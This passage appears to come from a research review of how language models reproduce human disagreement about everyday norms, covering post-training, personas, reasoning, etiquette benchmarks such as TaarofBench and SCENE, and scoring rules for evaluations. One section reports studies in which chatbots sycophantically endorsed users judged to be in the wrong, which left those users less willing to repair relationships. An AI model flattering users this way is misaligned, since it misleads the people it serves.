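Later studies mostly agree. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that for most general-purpose models, the percentages they stated were closer to human answers than the answers they gave when sampled repeatedly. The reverse tended to hold for models trained specifically on human behaviour. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model asked to name one travel destination gave nearly the same answer each time, but it listed 34 or 35 destinations when asked for a distribution. Training can reduce this mismatch. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models to answer in proportions listed in the prompt, which reduced their errors on opinion questions by 56% to 92%.

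### Everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to study moral disagreement. They collected 1,618 dilemmas, with an average of 32 human judgments each, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

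The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed. In the most divided cases, the share of GPT models' answers calling the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. On an evenly divided dilemma, the error would be 50 points for a model that always gave the same answer and zero for one that called the behaviour acceptable half the time. The models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

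Some of this pattern would appear even if a model always gave the majority's answer. Such a model would be at most 10 points off when at least 90% of people agree, and 40 to 50 points off when the split is between 50–50 and 60–40. The results therefore don't show that divisive dilemmas are harder for models to understand. Models may be able to predict the disagreement and still give their own verdict, since the method doesn't have them estimate what others would say.

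The models also gave less varied reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. However, the forum's users are not a representative sample, and they can read each other's comments before replying.

### How post-training changes the spread of answers

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training is the later training on example answers and human feedback. Since this feedback favours the most popular answers, post-training could make a model's answers less varied.

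Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested Llama 3.1 70B before post-training and after each stage of a published post-training series. The model read short profiles of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. The first stage, training on example answers, lowered this ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The later stages barely changed the ratio. Further training on survey answers raised accuracy to 57.9%, but the ratio fell to 0.50 overall and 0.11 for Nigeria. Adding randomness to this last version's answers changed only 3.7% of them, so it hardly helped.

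Post-training isn't the only cause of narrow predictions. As with estimates for different countries, a model with little information about a respondent does best by staying close to the typical answer. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept 67% to 85% of the variation in human answers, while a random forest, an ordinary statistical method with no post-training, kept 72%. Ziaei's base model also varied more than people did, so post-training replaced too much variation with too little. The narrower predictions were closer to individual respondents' answers on average, but they reflected the extent of disagreement less accurately.

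Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested whether post-trained models lose their knowledge of disagreement or just stop showing it. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economic issues in the United States. Each model answered repeatedly as a survey participant, and separately stated the percentages it expected. The table shows the total variation distance from the human answers:

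| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the sampled answers much worse in all three cases, but it improved the stated percentages of the two larger models. Those two could still estimate fairly well how opinions were divided, even though their own answers had become more uniform. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an error of 0.142 for its stated percentages, about half the 0.271 from assigning every answer an equal share. It may do less well on manners, because news reports include many poll results about the economy but few about habits such as whether guests clear the table.

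*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of post-training depends on how divided people are. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets, including surveys, moral dilemmas and economic games, and scored models' predictions of how people's answers were split, from 0 (no better than predicting equal shares) to 100 (perfect). Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as answers became more evenly divided and disappeared at roughly a 76–24 split for a two-option question. On more evenly divided questions, post-trained models did worse than base models. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained ones, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. But stated percentages usually suit post-trained models better, so the method probably doesn't explain why they did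 worse on divided questions.

Training a model on human answers can make its own answers more varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), three of four models gave answers that were too uniform on American and international surveys. Training on larger sets of human answers brought their diversity closer to the human level.

### Personas

Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person doesn't reliably reproduce disagreement. In PACT, personas reduced the rate error for OLMo and Qwen but increased it for DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. When Russo and colleagues assigned personas with ages and genders in proportion to those of forum users who had disclosed them, the results were slightly worse than those from GPT models given no persona. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups, such as Democrats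 and Republicans, about twofold.

Hu and colleagues asked models to state percentages instead of playing individuals. Five leading models of the time scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower for a specific group than for the whole population. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. The researchers chose the questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

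One difficulty is that people who fit the same description still disagree. In the PACT study, participants' age and gender had no significant effect on whether they followed the norm. Two young women from Brazil might give different answers about late coffee because one sleeps badly, a detail that the persona "a young woman from Brazil" leaves out. More detail can help. Ziaei cites a 2024 study in which models given two-hour interviews with participants reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

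### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning step by step could help a model consider why people might disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using human judgments of hate speech, emotion and the quality of chatbot answers. Their models had 8 to 671 billion parameters, and they tested most of them both by sampling answers and by asking for percentages. Stated percentages predicted disagreement better in over 90% of comparisons, though sampling was usually better at finding the majority's answer.

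The effect of reasoning depended on how the model had learned to reason. On the most disputed items, asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons. But models trained to reason on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, beat the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. In the sample of reasoning the researchers read, the reasoning from models trained this way was usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way, whereas the chat models' reasoning took account of people's different backgrounds.

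Other studies found little benefit from extra reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SimBench fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, when it reasoned first. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning generally brought a model's distribution of answers closer to the human one, but had little effect on how the model ranked the less popular answers.

Ni and colleagues also correlated the predicted amount of disagreement with the actual amount, much like PACT's uncertainty match. Without examples in the prompt, the best language model reached a correlation of 0.46 for hate speech and 0.23 for chatbot answers. DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels, reached 0.55 for hate speech but only 0.02 for chatbot answers.

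## How models behave in conversations and group chats

In most of the tests so far, researchers described a situation and asked a model about it. In a conversation, the model has to notice without being told that a norm applies. For example, a user might ask what to bring to dinner, or someone in a group chat might complain about an exam, and a careless reply could offend. Models seem to do much worse at this than their ratings of scenarios suggest. However, the evidence is limited because other models wrote much of the dialogue and judged most of the replies.

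### Bad advice and bad manners

A chatbot can break a norm by being rude to the user or by giving bad advice. It might tell someone visiting friends in Egypt to finish everything on the plate, when the custom there is to leave a little food to show that the host has been generous. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates norms among people from norms between a person and an AI. Some norms, such as a Canadian one against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited, belong to both groups. Restaurant manners apply only among people, because chatbots don't eat. Even where a norm applies to both, people may expect more deference from an AI than from each other.

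The classification also records which culture a norm belongs to, whether it holds generally or only in certain situations, and whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language. It also distinguishes norms worded as commands from those worded as descriptions, and norms upheld by law from those upheld by informal pressure.

To measure violations, the researchers took norms from NormAd, the etiquette benchmark for 75 countries, and created 40 prompts for each. The prompts varied in what the user wanted (a recommendation, a perspective, a piece of writing or an explanation), in how the request related to the norm, and in whether it mentioned the country. In some, the user openly challenged the norm. One language model picked the norms relevant to each prompt, and another decided whether the reply violated them.

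| Violation rate | Norms among people, no country | Norms among people, with country | Norms for the AI, no country | Norms for the AI, with country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Mentioning the country improved Gemini's advice but not that of the other two models. All three models broke the norms of Western countries, such as Sweden and the United States, less often than those of China or South Korea. Violation rates also varied with the kind of request and with whether the norm was general or tied to a situation.

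No human experts checked the verdicts, and the researchers present the figures only as a demonstration. It is unclear what should count as a violation when the prompt mentions no country, since a user who asks about finishing a meal may be somewhere the custom doesn't apply. For norms among people, the judge looked for replies that encouraged or justified a breach, so a reply that ignored the norm could pass. Claude's low violation rate may reflect caution as much as knowledge. Like NormAd, the test is also limited to one custom per country.

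### A cup of coffee in Tehran

The Persian ritual of *taarof* shows how one utterance can have two readings. Suppose a boss in an Iranian office gets up to pour some coffee and asks whether an employee would like some. The employee should decline at first, because the offer may be only politeness. But if an employee brings a special tea from their own culture to a meeting and asks the chief executive whether they would like to try it, it would be disrespectful for the chief executive to refuse. The two questions are almost the same, and a listener can tell which is a ritual offer only from the roles and the occasion.

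Both cases come from *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), which introduced TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-plays. About 70% call for *taarof*, and in the rest it would be out of place. The model plays one of the people and writes a single reply. GPT-4 then judges whether the reply meets an expectation that the researchers drew from academic and cultural sources and had five native speakers review. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

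They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, with 11 in each group:

| Replies that met the expectation | *Taarof* expected | *Taarof* out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60% | 87% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 82% | 91% |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom of *taarof*. Their usual mistake was to accept an offer or a compliment graciously, which is good manners in many other places. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but where *taarof* was called for, only 42% met the expectation. Non-Iranians sometimes misread the ritual in a less friendly way. One participant took offence when a host kept insisting on a piece of chocolate, and replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

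The overall scores are less useful than the two columns. DeepSeek V3 had the highest overall score, 56%, but a system that performed *taarof* in every scenario would have scored about 70%, even if it couldn't tell when *taarof* was appropriate.

These scores also understate what the models can do. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 37% to 69% where *taarof* was expected, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. With Egyptian customs, however, GPT-4o had done better in English. Twelve worked examples raised Llama 3's score from 37% to 58%, and further training on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79%, close to the native speakers' score.

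Models sometimes gave the correct reply for the wrong reason. In matched scenarios, GPT-4o met the expectation 44% of the time when the other person was a woman and 31% when the other person was a man. Its explanation was sometimes that men should pay for women, although the ritual required insisting on paying regardless of the other person's gender.

Native speakers agreed with one another 88% of the time, compared with 76% in each of the other groups, but nearly a fifth of their replies in the *taarof* scenarios still didn't meet the expected norm. If the 88% is the share of replies that sided with the majority in each scenario, it is a little higher than the share that met the expectation overall, which was about 85%. In at least a couple of scenarios, then, most native speakers must have given the "wrong" reply. Gohari Sadr and colleagues sensibly treat the native speakers' 82% as the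 ceiling for models, but the benchmark can't show whether the other replies were slips or came from people whose families do things differently.

### Three guests on Danish radio

Many social problems have several reasonable solutions, so a test with one expected reply doesn't suit them. For *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme in which listeners put their problems to a panel, usually of three guests. In one, a pregnant woman counts her mother, her father and her boyfriend's parents as three households and wants to rotate Christmas Eve between them. Her boyfriend counts by side of the family and objects that hers would have two years out of every three.

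The Aarhus University team gave models only the dilemma and the question "What should I do?", as a user might. One language model extracted the actions that each reply recommended or advised against, and another matched them with the actions the guests had discussed. The researchers calculated two scores. Explicit agreement is the share of matched actions on which the model and the guests took the same side. Stated agreement is the number of actions they agreed on divided by the total number of actions in both lists.

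Suppose the guests discuss eight actions and a model discusses ten. Four of the actions match, and the guests and the model take the same side on three of those. Explicit agreement is 3/4, or 0.75, and stated agreement is 3/18, or 0.17, so the average of the two is 0.46. The actual averages were 0.57 for Mistral Small 3.2, 0.52 each for Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.48 for Odin, a model from a Danish company.

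These figures understate how closely the models agreed with the guests. Under the published formula, two identical lists would score only 0.5 for stated agreement, because each shared action counts once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. A perfect average would therefore be 0.75. Every suggestion that the guests didn't make also lowers the score, so Mistral Small's success may be better explained by its answers being shorter than Mistral Large's than by any special knowledge of Danish manners. Models agreed more with the guests about neighbours and shared homes than about most other topics.

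The reference answers pool what was said in the studio without showing how many guests supported each suggestion, so a dilemma that split the panel produces the same kind of list as one on which everybody agreed. The guests are public figures on an entertainment programme and may avoid controversial advice. Human annotators found mistakes in 4% of the 1,095 matches they checked, but about a quarter of 300 reconstructed dilemmas had some problem, most often a missing detail. Kostiuk and colleagues didn't test whether the final scores correspond to people's judgments of agreement.

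### Hidden norms in a group chat

Small groups have norms that no national survey would record. One group of students may respond to bad exam results with sympathy, another with dark jokes. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests whether models detect such norms by placing a model in a simulated chat with three or four characters who follow an unstated norm. If the model breaks it, the characters react, for instance with an eye-roll emoji, silence, a mocking imitation or a direct rebuke. Each of the six models took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

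The researchers counted a repair when the model apologised, retracted its message or changed its style within three turns of a sanction. They also tested whether examples of others following the norm helped. For each chat, they compared how often such examples appeared before the model's first breach with the share of the model's later actions that were breaches. A negative correlation means that more examples went with fewer later breaches.

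| Model | Repairs after a sanction | Correlation between examples and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84% | −.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | −.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | −.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66% | −.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | −.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 58% | .007 |

Models repaired 80% of breaches after a direct rebuke but only 61% after mockery. The lower rate matters because groups often prefer hints to direct rebukes. Both rates are weak evidence that a model understood the norm, because a model that apologised whenever anyone seemed displeased would score well without identifying what it had done wrong.

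The correlations are better evidence of learning, but they could also have another cause. If a norm happens to suit a model's usual style, the model will tend to first break it only after many examples, and seldom afterwards. However, that should affect all six models, and only Claude and Gemini showed clear correlations, both modest.

Models' default styles explain some of the failures. Jacniacki and Bilski arranged the norms in opposing pairs, so no single style could satisfy both norms in a pair. Models complied 99% of the time when the group used informal address and 64% when it used formal address. Models also complied more often when the norm was to give full answers than when it was to give brief ones.

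In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) later tested newer models on 38 fixed chats, each of which called for a single reply. With an ordinary prompt, the eight models followed the hidden norm in 33% of the chats on average. When the prompt mentioned that there might be a repeated local pattern, the average rose to 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 37% to 84%, and Claude Fable 5 from 47% to 82%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. Gemini and Claude could evidently work out most of the norms but often didn't look for them without the hint. The starting scores are low partly because the researchers kept only chats in which a Gemini model's usual reply, given without seeing any examples, broke the norm.

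Models have more trouble when the norm is arbitrary. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), an AI newcomer answered difficult exam questions alongside two other AI agents. These agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a secret rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response." With only a memory of recent rounds, the newcomer rarely learned the rule, even with Claude Sonnet. Adding a component for working out the group's norm helped a good deal, though the results varied by model and type of rule.

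In a further test, the other agents also had pointless habits that they didn't enforce, such as inserting a triangle or the word "velmish". The newcomer copied these habits along with the rule, and still did so when copying them carried a penalty. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat less. The models treated whatever the group commonly did as required, although the group enforced only the rule.

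### Who objects, and how?

Someone thinking of breaking a norm may care more about who will mind than whether doing so is wrong. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 Americans how strangers, acquaintances, and close friends and family would and should react to 450 everyday violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear.

| People's expected reaction | Close friends and family | Acquaintances | Strangers |
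|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the person, verbally or physically | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

People expected those closest to the offender to speak up and strangers to stay out of it. They also expected gossip but disapproved of it.

Rai and colleagues tested six models, and all of them predicted too much punishment. They predicted gossip and verbal confrontation where people expected nothing to happen, although the commercial models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, predicted inaction more often for strangers. When the models were asked what observers should do, their answers shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models also rarely predicted that a violator's family would feel shame or guilt, which people thought fairly common.

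GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had more difficulty predicting sanctions than recognising violations. They judged how wrong and inappropriate the acts were much as people did, but their scores for predicting whether anyone would impose a sanction were far lower for strangers than for close ties. Part of that drop comes from the measure, which rewards finding sanctions and so penalises false alarms more heavily where sanctions are rare.

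Rai and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance. But the human answers are also predictions, and the researchers acknowledge that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, so the models may be exaggerating an error that people already make. Users who believe the models may come to think their neighbours are stricter than they are, which is how pluralistic ignorance starts.

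### Good ratings, poor conduct

Differences between the tasks may explain why these results don't match GPT-4.5's accurate estimates of American appropriateness ratings. A rating question makes clear that appropriateness matters, specifies the behaviour and requires only a number. In a chat, the model has to recognise the situation, generate suitable replies and depart from its usual style if necessary. Models improved greatly with a hint in LoSoNA and with Persian prompts in TaarofBench, which suggests that recognising the situation is often the hard part.

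The norms also differ. A model can learn from its training text that Americans dislike shouting in libraries, but not that a particular group of students jokes about exam results. It can therefore know American manners very well and still fail to adapt to that group.

A cleaner comparison would test the same models on the same norms in both ways. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* comes fairly close, with seven small models and one culture. On average, the models answered 77% of factual questions about Persian culture correctly but only 55% of questions that required applying customs to a situation, though the second kind may have been harder. Most of them also accepted proper behaviour far more readily than they rejected violations. Some endorsed both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated. Additional training on Persian text reduced Llama 3.1 8B's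 success at rejecting violations from 73% to 30%.

### Simulated friends and real users

In SCENE, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chats, played the other characters and judged the results, so the test may partly measure how well a model recognises Gemini's idea of an annoyed friend. SCENE also warns that the judge could favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Claude came first. Giving the judge the expected behaviour, as TaarofBench does, makes its verdicts more consistent, but can't show that the expectation is right or that a real person would have minded.

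For contested norms, a more serious problem is that the members of each simulated group share the same norm. In SCENE, a scripted character broke the group's norm in only 2% of chats. In a real chat, two friends might want jokes about the exam while a third wants sympathy, and any reply would disappoint somebody. A model could do very well in SCENE without having to handle such a disagreement.

Evidence from real users is scarcer, and most of it concerns the slightly different question of whether chatbots flatter people. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of the cases where a Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the same paper, participants who discussed conflicts with a live, sycophantic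 chatbot became more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who used a non-sycophantic version. Together with Rai and colleagues' results, this suggests that a user could hear from a chatbot both that they did nothing wrong and that everyone will gossip about them.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to sound more open to the other person's view without changing their conclusions, and automated measures then scored the replies as more sycophantic. An automated judge of norm violations could confuse tone with substance in the same way. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared models in their chat applications with the same models accessed through the programming interface that developers use, and found that their social sycophancy differed. Tests run through that interface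 may therefore not describe what ordinary users see.

Other studies of real use don't measure norm compliance directly. *GCAgent* (2026) describes AI agents that took part in real group chats for 350 days. The number of messages rose by 29% and users reported high satisfaction, but more activity doesn't necessarily mean that the agents followed the groups' norms. In a survey by the AI company Cohere (2026), some users said that AI had violated their cultural norms. These reports show that the problem exists outside simulations, but not how common it is.

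Real users may also give a chatbot much less to learn from than SCENE's characters, who reacted in more than 99% of the chats where the model broke a norm. When a conversation went wrong, participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) often just repeated themselves or gave up on the chatbot. Some didn't know they could give feedback. Leaving after a rude reply is a sanction, but the model receives no further message that would show it.

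## How an evaluation should score a model when people disagree

The friends in SCENE's simulated chats almost always shared one norm, so Jacniacki and Bilski could score a model by whether it followed that norm. When group members disagree, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as a good answer. Researchers have proposed several scoring rules for such cases, and a model can do very well under one and badly under another.

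### Five scoring rules

The usual rule gives a model a point for matching the majority label, the answer that most raters gave. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, because nearly everyone agrees about them. The rule is also cheap to apply, which probably explains why most benchmarks use it. But on contested questions, a small panel often misidentifies the majority view. If 60% of a population approves of something, three randomly chosen raters will produce the label "not acceptable" about 35% of the time, and five raters about 32% of the time. Some researchers drop the questions on which raters disagree. Plank objects that this wastes data, and it would also remove most of the questions from a test of contested norms.

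An evaluator can instead compare the model's answers with the full distribution of people's answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They recommend this for models that stand in for a population, such as when testing a survey before people take it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists the survey question collections OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as widely used benchmarks of this kind. Plank wants evaluators to report such measures alongside ordinary accuracy, and notes that most papers proposing new methods for learning from disagreement still test their models against one correct answer.

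To score a model separately for each group, the evaluator tells the model whose perspective to take, or gives it enough context to work this out, and compares its answers with that group's. Sorensen and colleagues call this steerable pluralism. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the idea to organisations, and requires a model to adopt an organisation's policy rather than just imitate its decisions.

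The acceptable-set rule allows more than one right answer. Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They call the set of reasonable answers the Overton window, after the term for the range of political ideas that the public will tolerate. An evaluator could pass a model that gives any answer in the set, but Sorensen and colleagues want a reply to present all of them. One system did this by combining a main model with several others that represented different communities. Later, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to present several perspectives.

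Finally, an evaluator can choose a jury and treat its verdict as the correct answer. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that no classifier can please every user, so its builders should decide openly whose judgment it follows. Their system learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would judge a new comment. Someone then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system predicts its verdict. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries to decide whether comments were toxic. Compared with the people who labelled a large toxicity dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the verdicts.

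The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a problem looks solved. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxic-comment classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.73 when the researchers properly accounted for people outside the majority.

### Sixty people approve and forty object

Suppose that, of 100 people in a town, 60 approve of a dinner guest clearing the plates and 40 object. A guest asks three models, "Should I clear the plates?"

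- The steady model always says yes.
- The random model says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time.
- The asking model says that about 60 in 100 people would approve, and asks what sort of dinner it is.

| Scoring rule | Steady model | Random model | Asking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% correct | 60% correct | No verdict |
| Distance from the response distribution | 40 points | 0 points | 0 points, using the split it reports |
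| Agreement with each of two groups that both split 60–40 | 60% | 52% | No verdict |
| Any acceptable answer will do | Passes | Passes | Passes if its later advice is acceptable |
| Reply must cover every acceptable answer | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Jury of 12, seven of whom approve | 100% correct | 60% correct | No verdict |

(The rows on acceptable answers assume that 40% support is enough to make an answer acceptable.)

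A test that allows only two answers, such as PACT, has to mark a model that asks a question wrong or exclude its reply, even though a guest might find that reply the most useful.

The choice of distance measure also matters. Cross-entropy, one of the measures Plank lists, penalizes false certainty heavily but barely separates an accurate estimate from a 50% guess. The penalty for each person's answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer, and cross-entropy is the average of these penalties. On this item, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% gets the best possible score, 0.673. A model that gives 50% scores 0.693, and one that gives 99% scores 1.85. The steady model gives no probability to an answer that 40 people chose, so its penalty is infinite.

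Plank also lists a correlation much like PACT's uncertainty match. This correlation can't detect when a model reverses the split, because a 40–60 split is as divided as a 60–40 one.

### Why prediction and conduct need separate scores

If a guest's host is equally likely to be any of the 100 people, the random model gives worse advice than the steady model, even though it reproduces the town's opinions perfectly and the steady model ignores the minority. The host agrees with the steady model's advice 60% of the time. The random model answers yes to 60% of guests, and 60% of those guests have a host who approves. It answers no to the other 40%, and 40% of those have a host who objects. The host therefore agrees with the random model's advice in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

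Its advice is also arbitrary. Two guests at the same table could ask the same question and get opposite answers for no reason related to them or the dinner. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Advice on manners doesn't need much control, but the guest still wants to know what this host would like.

When people disagree about a norm, an evaluation can test a model in two ways. The first is to ask the model "What share of people here would approve?" and score its answer against the distribution of people's responses. The second is to have the model give advice or act, and score the result by how the people affected would receive it.

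Whether the model that asks deserves a higher score for conduct depends on why people disagree. Suppose 60 of the 100 hosts are giving an informal supper and 40 a formal dinner. If 55 of the informal hosts would welcome help but only 5 of the formal ones would, a model that asks whether the meal is formal and advises accordingly will suit 55 + 35 = 90 hosts. If 60% of each group would welcome help, the answer won't improve the model's advice, which will suit only 60 hosts.

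Questions also take up the guest's time, so an evaluation could subtract, say, 5 points for asking one. The model that asks would then score 85 to the steady model's 60 if the setting matters, and 55 to 60 if it doesn't. A good test would include both kinds of item, so that a model that always asks scores lower than one that asks only when the answer would change its advice.

A good conduct score may not reveal the policy that produced it. In one domain that *Whose Alignment?* studied, models made decisions with similar accuracy, but their decision processes differed greatly in how well they matched the organisation's. The steady model might answer yes because guests ought to help, or because most people in town approve. To tell these apart, an evaluator could add that the host has asked everyone to stay seated. If the model still answers yes, its answer probably didn't take the host into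 account.

### When every objector belongs to one group

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 people grew up on the coast and 40 in the hills. The objectors might be spread evenly, with 24 from the coast and 16 from the hills, or they might be exactly the 40 people from the hills. The asking model now asks where the host grew up and follows the majority there. Here is how often each model's advice would suit a host from each group.

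| | Spread evenly: coast | Spread evenly: hills | All from the hills: coast | All from the hills: hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Random model | 52% | 52% | 60% | 40% |
| Asking model | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The town splits 60–40 in both cases, so the majority label and the response distribution don't change. The steady model's overall score also stays at 60%. Only the separate scores show that the model is now wrong about every host from the hills. Gordon and colleagues make this point about classifiers that predict how many people will object to a comment, since people who have to act on the prediction usually need to know who objects and why.

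Ranking models by their score for the worst-served group can also reward arbitrary advice. It would put the random model (40%) above the steady model (0%), and a model that tossed a fair coin would rank above both because it would suit half the hosts in each group. Sorensen and colleagues suggest keeping the scores separate and calling one model an improvement on another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. By that standard, neither the steady nor the random model improves on the other, but the asking model improves on both.

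A jury works better when nobody can ask and one decision has to serve everyone, as when a hotel programs a robot to clear tables. A jury of 12 with seats in proportion to the town's population would have seven members from the coast and five from the hills, and would approve. If one coastal seat went to the hills, the jury would tie, and if two did, it would object. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest such change that reverses a verdict, which shows how much a decision depends on the choice of jury.

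Drawing jurors at random doesn't remove this sensitivity. If 60% of a large population approves and 40% objects, a random jury of 12 will approve about two-thirds of the time, tie 18% and object 16%. The system therefore draws many juries with the specified make-up, averages the predictions within each, and takes the median of those averages.

### How to tell error from disagreement

All five rules assume that the 40 objections are real, but some might be mistakes. Plank distinguishes errors, such as those people make when their attention wanders, from plausible variation in people's answers, which she calls human label variation. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the answers can't all be right.

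Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, identify three reasons raters give different answers. Raters may interpret a question differently, make mistakes, or think that several answers are reasonable but have to choose one.

The simplest check for mistakes is to ask the same people again. These are the shares who would give the same answer both times under three explanations of the 60–40 split:

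| Explanation | Same answer twice |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a firm view and never slips | 100% |
| Everyone has a firm view but ticks the wrong box 10% of the time | 82% |
| Everyone is undecided and approves 60% of the time | 52% |

A 10% rate of slips could not produce this split alone, because it would lead to only about 10 objections if the whole town approved. Slips also make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. With 10% slips, a 60–40 result means that 62.5% really approve. The second round should come a few weeks after the first, or people may remember what they ticked.

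People can also make the same mistake twice, so repetition isn't enough, but asking for reasons helps to catch these mistakes. An objector who writes that Nadia shouldn't have taken food from other people's plates has misunderstood what she did, while one who writes that a guest in the kitchen embarrasses the host has understood and disapproves. Plank recommends collecting such explanations and publishing each person's answers instead of only the totals. People may make up a reason afterwards, but it usually still shows what they thought the question was about.

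Clearer wording can remove some of the remaining variation, but the right change depends on what was unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the question leaves out context, from vagueness, where it uses a poorly defined concept. "Nadia cleared the plates" is ambiguous because it leaves out whether the host wanted help. "Appropriate" is vague because it could mean harmless, polite or what most people do. Adding that the host was tired would reduce the ambiguity, but people would still disagree about what "appropriate" means.

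The evaluator should also ask people which situation they imagined, which few of the surveys of everyday norms did. If the two sides had different dinners in mind, as Omar and Ruth may have, the evaluator should split the item in two. If people who pictured the same dinner still disagree after a second round, and their reasons make sense, the disagreement is real and the model should have to deal with it.

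The third source in Guerdan and colleagues' list, having to tick one box, calls for a different remedy. They propose letting raters select every answer that they find reasonable, which they call a response set. The following two towns would both split 60–40 if people had to choose one answer:

| Raters who find reasonable | Town with firm views | Easy-going town |
|---|---|---|
| Only "fine" | 60 | 30 |
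| Only "not fine" | 40 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 50 |

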